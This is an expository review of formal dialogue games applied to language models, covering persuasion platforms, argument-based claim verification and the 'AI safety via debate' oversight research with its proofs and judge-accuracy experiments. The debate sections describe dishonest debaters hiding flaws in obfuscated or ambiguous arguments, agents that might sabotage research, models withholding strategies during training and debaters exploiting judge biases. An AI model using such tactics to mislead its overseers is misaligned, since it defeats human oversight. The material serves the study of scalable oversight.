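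Experiments matter more directly for persuasion. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a persuasive agent avoid topics that might reveal an objection, even one it can answer, because the answer may not fully restore confidence. On this advice, Paul should not mention the newspaper reports about airbags. An agent advising Olga should still mention them, even if she ends up less confident in the car than the formal semantics predict.

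## Language models as players of formal dialogue games

Most of the agents described so far choose from arguments that a designer has written in a logical language. A language model can write its own arguments on almost any subject, but it writes them in ordinary sentences, while the rules of a dialogue game apply to moves such as *claim* and *why*. The system therefore has to translate each sentence into a move, update the commitment stores and work out which replies are legal. Designers often use a language model for these tasks too, so the system can make mistakes in applying the rules.

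### Turning sentences into moves

Robinson and colleagues built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and models debate under a version of Prakken's persuasion protocol. After each turn, a model labels every sentence as a *claim*, *why*, *since*, *concede*, *retract* or *question*. Its input includes the two previous turns, because the label can depend on context. "It has an airbag" is a *since* if the other player has just asked why the car is safe, and otherwise a *claim*.

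Three models, tested on 60 hand-labelled sentences, all scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure that averages accuracy across the six types, with 1 being perfect. Many errors came from confusing *why* with *question*. Without *why*, the best model's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78, so other mistakes were common too. The instructions also require the model to label any sentence containing the word "why" as a *why*. If Paul said "That is why I trust this car", the system would treat him as challenging Olga.

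Confusing two kinds of question may do little harm, but a mislabelled concession can end the debate. Suppose Olga says, "I accept that it's safe in town." If the system labels this as a concession that the car is safe, she loses. The average score doesn't show how often the system makes such mistakes.

Commitment stores are harder to update in natural language than in a logical language, where two claims are the same if they have the same formula. PERSUASIO uses a model to check whether a new statement is already in the speaker's store or similar to one that is, and adds it only if it is neither. But similar statements can commit a speaker to different things. If Paul first claims that the car is safe in town and later that it is safe, the system may drop the second claim, and Olga can no longer hold him to it. Robinson and colleagues measured errors in labelling, but not in this step.

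In PERSUASIO's basic configuration, the model's instructions include the table of legal replies, and the model has to follow it. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stricter system with 14 types of move, in which a program rejects invalid moves and prompts the model to try again. The program catches moves in the wrong format, but it could still accept a new proposal that the model has labelled as a challenge.

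Dialogue that follows the rules can also be tedious. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, the system that Yuan and colleagues developed from Mackenzie's DC. In early tests, the model sometimes challenged every statement a user made, and the rules gave it too little guidance on when to concede. De Wynter and Yuan therefore limited its questions and added rules for conceding.

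### Whether rules improve the arguments

In the main experiment, people debated topics of their choice, 28 times with the model that followed DE and 10 times with ordinary ChatGPT. They rated the DE model as more persuasive (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1) and conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with it, compared with 1 of the 10 with ChatGPT. About 11% said they had changed their position after debating the DE model, and 3% after debating ChatGPT, but the second figure cannot be right for ten people, since 3% of ten is less than one person.

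It is unclear whether the rules also helped the model win. One passage of the paper reports that independent annotators thought the human had won 44% of the debates with rules and 30% of those without. Another gives 29% and 50%, which would reverse the conclusion. Only the model with DE wrote down, before each reply, what it thought its opponent's position and strategy were, and this planning alone could have made it more persuasive.

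De Wynter and Yuan also asked four other models to analyse the debates, for example by judging whether a speaker had given any reasons for a thesis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, while the annotators' agreement with each other on these questions was 0.86. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue successfully without understanding the argument, but many people who argue well would also struggle to apply an annotation scheme. The result is more worrying for systems like PERSUASIO, which use a model as a referee, although the models tested are now old.

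Prakash tested whether structure helps a group of models make decisions. Four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash either used the 14 types of move in a staged deliberation or debated freely, and another model scored the results out of 10:

| System | All 45 tasks | 5 tasks that require combining partial information | 5 routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured deliberation | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 |
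| One model alone | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 |

The deliberation did best on tasks where no single perspective is enough, like those for which Black and Hunter designed their inquiries. It did much worse on routine tasks, and used about 62 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one model alone. The typed moves may not explain the gain. A version that kept the stages but let the models write freely scored 8.32, though the comparison is rough because one score covers 25 tasks and the other covers all 45.

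Prakash also proves that every session ends. The proof relies on limits to the number of rounds and options, and on a fixed procedure that chooses a winner if the group has not converged. It therefore guarantees a decision but not agreement, and about half the sessions needed the fallback procedure.

### PERSUASIO's two rankings

Robinson and colleagues wanted to know whether the debaters who seem most persuasive also win under formal rules. They compared 13 computer science undergraduates with nine model configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each played in three ways:

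- The basic version wrote each reply directly.
- A multi-agent version had separate model calls write candidate sentences for each legal type of reply, then choose among them.
- A third version also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments.

All 192 debates concerned government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. Models debated each other 144 times, people debated models 36 times, and people debated each other 12 times. The human debaters did not know whether their opponent was a person.

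The formal ranking came from wins and losses, with draws counting as half a win for each side. For the other ranking, crowdworkers compared speakers in 1,386 pairs of excerpts, each four turns long. Seven people judged each pair, which gave 9,702 judgements. The table shows some of the results:

| Debater | Rank for perceived persuasiveness | Rank for formal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
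| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

The nine model configurations took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a human came first and the two configurations rated most persuasive placed in the middle. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing well, and that the reverse is true of humans.

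The second part of this conclusion is too strong. The paper's text reports that humans took six of the top ten formal places, but its table shows five, and humans also took all of the bottom eight. The average formal rank was 8 for the models and about 14 for the humans, so the models did better on average in both rankings, though their lead was smaller in the formal one.

Each human's rank is also uncertain, because the 13 students made only 60 appearances in total, fewer than five each on average, compared with 36 for each model configuration. Human 10 may therefore have come first because of a handful of debates. Mistral Medium never faced a human. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the rankings was larger than chance would produce. The two rankings place 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, whereas the average for unrelated rankings would be 50%.

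### Willingness to concede

Robinson and colleagues call the formal result "logical persuasiveness", but the system never evaluates the logic of the arguments. Only a concession or retraction decides a debate, so a debater who ignores every objection can still get a draw.

Each model also judges for itself whether it has conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to admit defeat than others, which would distort the ranking. The way they built the models could also distort it. The instructions rank concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves, but the multi-agent versions write three possible concessions whenever conceding is legal and consider them for the reply. This might help explain why the versions with retrieval, which also work this way, did worse in the formal ranking, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

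Later experiments suggest that the problem could be large. When users challenged correct answers in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 models yielded in at most 25% of conversations and Llama in 96% to 100%. In PERSUASIO, Llama would probably lose more debates than GPT-6 models even with equally good arguments. The GPT-4o version in PERSUASIO dates from August 2024, so the PERSUASIO results are weak evidence of how current models would rank.

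Willingness to concede also depends on the position a model has to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned models positions to argue for, some of them false. One false position was that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 (the right answer is day 9). Models assigned such a position conceded 54% of the time. In a later experiment, which left out the two questions with the most concessions, models conceded in none of 702 conversations. Conceding the sourdough question is right, but PERSUASIO's rules would count it as a defeat.

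A model's concession may not reflect a change in its internal state. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined four open-weight models that changed their answers to match a unanimous majority. When the researchers hid a model's earlier answer from it, its internal activity still often represented the premise behind that answer. Models can also agree with an objection without changing their answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), when models from different families strongly agreed with an objection to their answer, they switched only 55% of the time. Hamblin's distinction between commitment and belief therefore seems useful for language models too.

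Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing their results with those of a neutral judge. The debater would then have no say in whether it had lost, but a model might not be a good judge of persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments had changed someone's mind. Another option is Prakken's running score, which would penalise a debater for leaving an objection unanswered. The system would then have to identify which earlier statement each sentence attacks, which adds another chance for error.

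### Letting a person decide what follows

A designer can also use a model to find possible contradictions and leave the decision to a person. In Allen's *Elenchus* (2026), a human expert builds a position from commitments and denials, and a model looks for tensions in it. Suppose Paul commits to the claim that his car is safe but denies that its brakes work. The model suggests that he cannot hold both. If Paul agrees, he gives one up, and the system records that a safe car must have working brakes. If he disagrees, he can contest the tension, and the system does not record the rule.

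A false alarm uses up one of Paul's turns. A contradiction that the model misses is more serious, because nothing prompts him to look for it. Elenchus also avoids DC's need for a list of immediate inferences before play begins. It builds the list from the expert's answers, and each entry can be traced to the exchange in which the expert accepted it.

Allen tried this on PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from. A single session produced rules that matched documented reasons for the standard's design. The protocol suits this kind of work because it is meant to record the expert's view. It would work less well for a dispute, since Paul could contest any inference that undermined his claim.

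### When short messages are enough

Some agents need to agree on how to divide work but have no reason to argue in full sentences. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case in the game Minecraft. In one task, the first agent knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, but only the second knows which of them should make it. If the second agent should make it, the first should hand over planks. Otherwise, the first should deliver the finished table.

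The agents used free dialogue, messages with fully labelled fields (JSON), or a compact code for what the sender will do and what it wants its partner to do. With a small model trained for each format, all three succeeded in all 128 test tasks. The median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with the compact code and 7.1 seconds with either of the others. Since the labelled messages had just as much structure as the compact code, the time saving came from shorter messages. With a larger model, DeepSeek, the compact code succeeded in 768 of 768 trials, while free dialogue succeeded in 766 and used 2.8 times as many tokens.

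A program also checked whether the agents kept their commitments. In tests where a model had to work out the assignment from a written description, 2,198 attempts failed after the agents had made a commitment. In 2,181 of these, the agents did exactly what they had agreed to do, but it was the wrong job. Clear commitments make performance easy to check, but they don't correct a misunderstanding about the task. These results come from a setting with a fixed set of skills, where the agents had nothing to persuade each other of.

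### Calculating a verdict from a model's arguments

Instead of following a whole dialogue, a system can have a model write arguments for and against a claim and then use a formal semantics to weigh them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, do this in three steps:

1. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a longer version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these.
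2. The model gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. A gradual semantics called DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final score, and the system labels the claim true if this is above 0.5.

To combine several attackers with strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, DF-QuAD computes 1 − (1 − *v*₁)…(1 − *v*ₙ). It does the same for supporters. If the claim starts at *b*, the combined attack is *a* and the combined support is *s*, the final score is:

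- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if support is stronger
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if attack is at least as strong

One example claim in the paper is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. Starting from a neutral 0.5, the claim would end at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the system would classify it as true.

A user who disagrees with the result can change a score or add an argument. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final score, and strengthening one on the other side never raises it. In one example, a user lowered the score of a fallacious attack from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict. The calculation shows how the verdict follows from the scores, but not why the model assigned those scores.

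The arguments did little for accuracy. These are GPT-4o's results on 500 medical claims:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 85% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 82% |
| One argument on each side, starting from the model's confidence | 83% |
| One argument on each side, starting from 0.5 | 74% |

Accuracy with a neutral start, where only the arguments count, was 11 percentage points lower than when the model was simply asked for an answer. The third method therefore seems to get most of its accuracy from the model's initial confidence.

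More recent results are better for the formal calculation. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) used a version of DF-QuAD on six sets of debate-based tasks and reached 78.4% accuracy. A model that judged the same arguments as text reached 73.9%, and one that also received the graph, the scores and the same starting confidence reached 75.1%. The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests the calculation used the same information better than the model did. The calculation's gain over asking a specialised decision model directly was smaller, at 1.4 percentage points. The order of the arguments also doesn't affect the calculation, whereas Sanayei and colleagues found that order affected how well models reproduced a formal ranking.

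A false claim may still get a high score if the model does not generate a decisive objection. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models, so one model can supply an objection that another omits.

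## AI debate as a dialogue game and what is proved about it

A second model has more reason to look for missing objections if it is rewarded for beating the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using such contests to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The debaters usually go by the names Alice and Bob, and the basic game has five parts:

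1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or temperatures. If both debaters are strong, each picks the line of argument most likely to win, so this short exchange is evidence about how the other possible exchanges would have gone.

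Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### What the game leaves out

The table compares the proposal with Prakken's 2005 persuasion framework.

| Part | Persuasion framework | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Locutions | Claim, why, since, concede, retract | Any short statement |
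| Legal replies | Each move attacks or surrenders to an earlier one | No restriction |
| Commitments | A public store for each player | An opening answer, but no store |
| End | The players stop, or have no legal move | A fixed number of statements |
| Outcome | Calculated from the replies | The judge's verdict |

AI debate is a form of conflict resolution, in which a debater can lose without conceding. The judge has to do most of what the rules do in a persuasion game. For example, Irving and colleagues want Alice to lose if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. They also want Bob to win if he makes one successful objection, even if he ignores her other points. These are instructions to the judge, who may not follow them.

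Even a small commitment can affect who wins a debate. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the debaters revealed six pixels to a judge program that could not see the rest. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not have to.

### Why a limited judge can settle hard questions

In the theoretical case for debate, the judge is a reliable algorithm rather than a human, and its running time is polynomial in the length of the question. Without help, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater supplies evidence, it can also settle questions in NP, whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the evidence.

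A second debater lets the judge settle harder problems. Parsons and colleagues showed that deciding whether some consistent set of Paul's beliefs entails that his car is safe is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Suppose Alice claims that such a set exists. She names the beliefs and describes a case in which they are all true, which shows that they are consistent. Bob looks for a case in which they are all true but the car is not safe. The judge only has to check the cases they give, and if both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she is right.

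Alice wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question, *x* is her statement, *y* is Bob's, and *H* is the judge's test. Each further turn adds another quantifier. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

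Counting primes shows how a debate can narrow a large claim to one that is easy to check. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob chooses which half to challenge.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
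| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, then checks whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. If a total is false, at least one of the two counts that make it up is also false, so Bob always has something to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one row, so a debate about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would need 100 rows.

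The judge may not need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider an answer computed by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to find the gate and three more to check it, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

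All these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which count is false. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can exploit an honest one's inability to find the error.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Quick tests show it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. Both debaters know at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and the honest one can only guess which one contains the false claim. If an argument has a single flaw and the honest debater must guess which half contains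 it 20 times in a row, the chance of finding it is less than one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they were able to construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Their method is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a subclaim that an honest debater might make, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
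2. Argue that it is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Repeat this for the subclaim.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

A judge cannot reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says that there probably is one, and nearly every step the judge might check is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a fatal flaw, either because the argument is short or because only a large number of errors could overturn it.

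In AI debate, an honest debater may know that a counterargument exists but be unable to state it. Prakken's theorem about his persuasion framework avoids this problem by requiring the players to have made every relevant counterargument.

### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can also exploit ambiguity. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, with three between 1 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, and she gets five by counting 5 twice. If Bob challenges either count, she can say that the range he challenged includes 5 and the other does not.

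The remedy is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. Bob can later ask Alice's copy whether each range includes 5. The copy has no information about which count he will challenge, so it cannot adapt its answer. If it answers that both ranges include 5, Bob objects that they overlap, and if it answers that only one does, he challenges the count for the other. If Alice contradicts her copy, Bob can quote the copy's answer to the judge.

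Cross-examination thus serves much the same purpose as a commitment store, but a copy of a player can answer questions that nobody asked at the time, whereas an ordinary store records only what the player has said. Cross-examination also allows a tactic that Prakken's framework could not accommodate, in which a prosecutor asks a witness questions without revealing their purpose.

When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. But it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Alice can answer consistently about an argument whose flaw she cannot find.

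### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument. In their example, she follows instructions for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. For these, Alice predicts what people would say. She records every step, and Bob may point to one he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step.

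Suppose the instructions take *T* steps, and each question that needs human judgement is *l* bits long. If people always give the same answer to the same question, there is a protocol with cross-examination in which:

- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power;
- the honest debater needs time O(*T* log *T*), not much more than it takes to follow the instructions;
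- the judge needs time O(*l* log *T*) and a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is.

People often disagree, so another version has Alice state probabilities. She might say that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice loses if her figure is too far from the sample's result. To limit how much small errors can add up, the theorem for this version assumes that a small change in the probabilities of the human answers changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* times as much. Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can increase that rate. The number of human judgements grows with *K*².

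These theorems compare the debate's outcome with the result of following the instructions and asking people at every step that calls for judgement, whereas Black and Hunter compare the outcomes of their inquiries with what follows from the agents' pooled beliefs. If people would get those steps wrong, the debate may also reach the wrong outcome. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

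### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into smaller ones but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and may say that his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. A human judges the last subclaim.

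Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point. Under the old rules she would probably have won, but now she earns very little.

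The theorem requires arguments to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do is stable with ρ = 4. A conclusion that requires all of 1,000 subclaims to be true has ρ = 1,000.

For debates with *d* levels of subclaims, the theorem has two parts:

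- **Completeness:** If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If these conditions fail for a small fraction of questions, the guarantee fails for at most twice that fraction.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *P* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

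A high average reward is therefore evidence that Alice usually answers correctly, but a high reward in one debate is much weaker evidence that her answer in that debate is correct. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number must stay small.

The soundness result holds even if Alice's argument is unstable. However, the protocol also rejects unstable correct arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

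### A simpler protocol and its limits

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice says whether each subclaim is true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit, ρ, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on the structure of her argument.

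Suppose Alice says that most papers on a subject support some claim because two-thirds of them do. If most do not, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mistake if he checks one of her supporting papers at random. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could change the result, and his chance might be only 1 in 50.

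With *d* levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this is 1 in 64. Alice might then win nearly every time with a false answer, so a single win would be almost no evidence that her answer is true. Repeating the debate about 300 times would give Bob a 99% chance of exposing her, whereas checking everything, with 99 subclaims at each level, would take nearly a million checks.

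In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does, and this holds for each question, not only on average. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for answers can do much better. The number of answers it must ask for grows at least in proportion to ρ^*d*. If a conclusion depends on every subclaim being true, this is about as much work as checking them all.

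*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system, rather than two debaters, convinces the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theory should focus on learning, since a proof that a winning strategy exists does not show that training will find it.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

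1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. With such play, the agent's answers are mostly correct.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The theorems mainly support claim 2. Claim 1 could fail if a model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training, such as counterarguments it is hiding from people, because training then never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet has a robust way to rule this out.

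Claim 2 has gaps as well. Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so Alice could use a term in different senses in different subclaims, as she did with "between". Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols will combine the two methods. They also leave open how to show that the arguments needed for AI research are stable.

Finally, the judges must not make systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if judges share a bias, training could reward debaters for exploiting it. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and did not think existing methods could support a strong argument for safety.

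## Whether the winner of an argument dialogue is right

Researchers can measure how accurate a judge is by setting debates on questions whose answers they already know and counting how often the judge picks the right side. This tests whether the winner is right, which most proofs about dialogue games do not settle.

### Four things a win can show

Suppose Paul argues that his car is safe because the garage reported that its airbag works. Olga has read the same report and knows of no objection, so she concedes. Paul's win could show any of four things:

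1. The other side gave up. Olga did.
2. The claim survives the arguments exchanged. Nobody attacked Paul's argument, so it belongs to the grounded extension.
3. The claim follows from everything the participants know. If Paul and Olga pooled their beliefs, they would still find no objection.
4. The claim is true. Here it is false, because the garage mixed up two cars and Paul's airbag is broken.

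Even a sound and complete inquiry would not have exposed the mistake, because neither of them had any information that pointed to it.

An observer can check the first two from the transcript. Checking the third requires access to the participants' private beliefs, and checking the fourth requires testing the airbag.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, argue about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotes from it, which the software marked as genuine. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

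Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection but had language models do all the debating. They also measured how well judges did with no help. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
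| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate between copies of GPT-4 in 2023 gave judges no advantage over hearing from a single GPT-4 consultant, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

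Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges of human debates reached wrong verdicts. In 46% of these verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. These percentages come from only about 24 verdicts, but they suggest that better debaters and more patient judges would lead to fewer wrong verdicts.

In these experiments, the story determines the answer and both debaters have read it, so whatever follows from their shared information is also true. The results therefore show how well a judge can recover what the debaters know, but not whether debate can correct a mistake they share. The results also depend on the verified quotes because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story.

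An accuracy of 76% gives every winner a 76% chance of being right only if both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, as they were here. If other evidence gives an answer only a 10% chance of being right, and the judge errs equally often in both directions, winning the debate raises that chance to about 26%.

### When the judge has the same information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and judges of equal or lower ability chose between two answers. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They did clearly better with debate than alone only on the reading tasks, where they had no access to the text, and even there they did no better than judges who were given the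 text. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

Consultancy, in which a single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, is a weak baseline because nobody would choose such an adviser. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, judges accepted that answer as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

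Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let models choose what to defend. A proposer solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and in the debate condition a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The judge, a weaker model than the debaters, could see the problem and the solution. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, including Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

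In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through that input. A judge that only notes the critic's disagreement learns little. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken.

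It is hard to separate these conditions from general ability with only five pairs. In the later *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics problems and conclude that debate helps judges above a certain level of capability.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. Almost all the benefit in this experiment came from a single independent objection, whereas much of the research on dialogue games concerns replies to replies.

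### Judges who already have a view

People judging a public controversy often have a reason to favour one answer, unlike a judge who has never read the story being debated. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o debated the claims and could cite reference sources.

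| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, whom a lone adviser often misled. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

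In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think US policy in the 1970s only supported research into them.

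Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it may seem, because the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished only nine points higher. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, a final gap of that size could be due to chance. Individual verdicts after debate were also not much more accurate than a coin toss.

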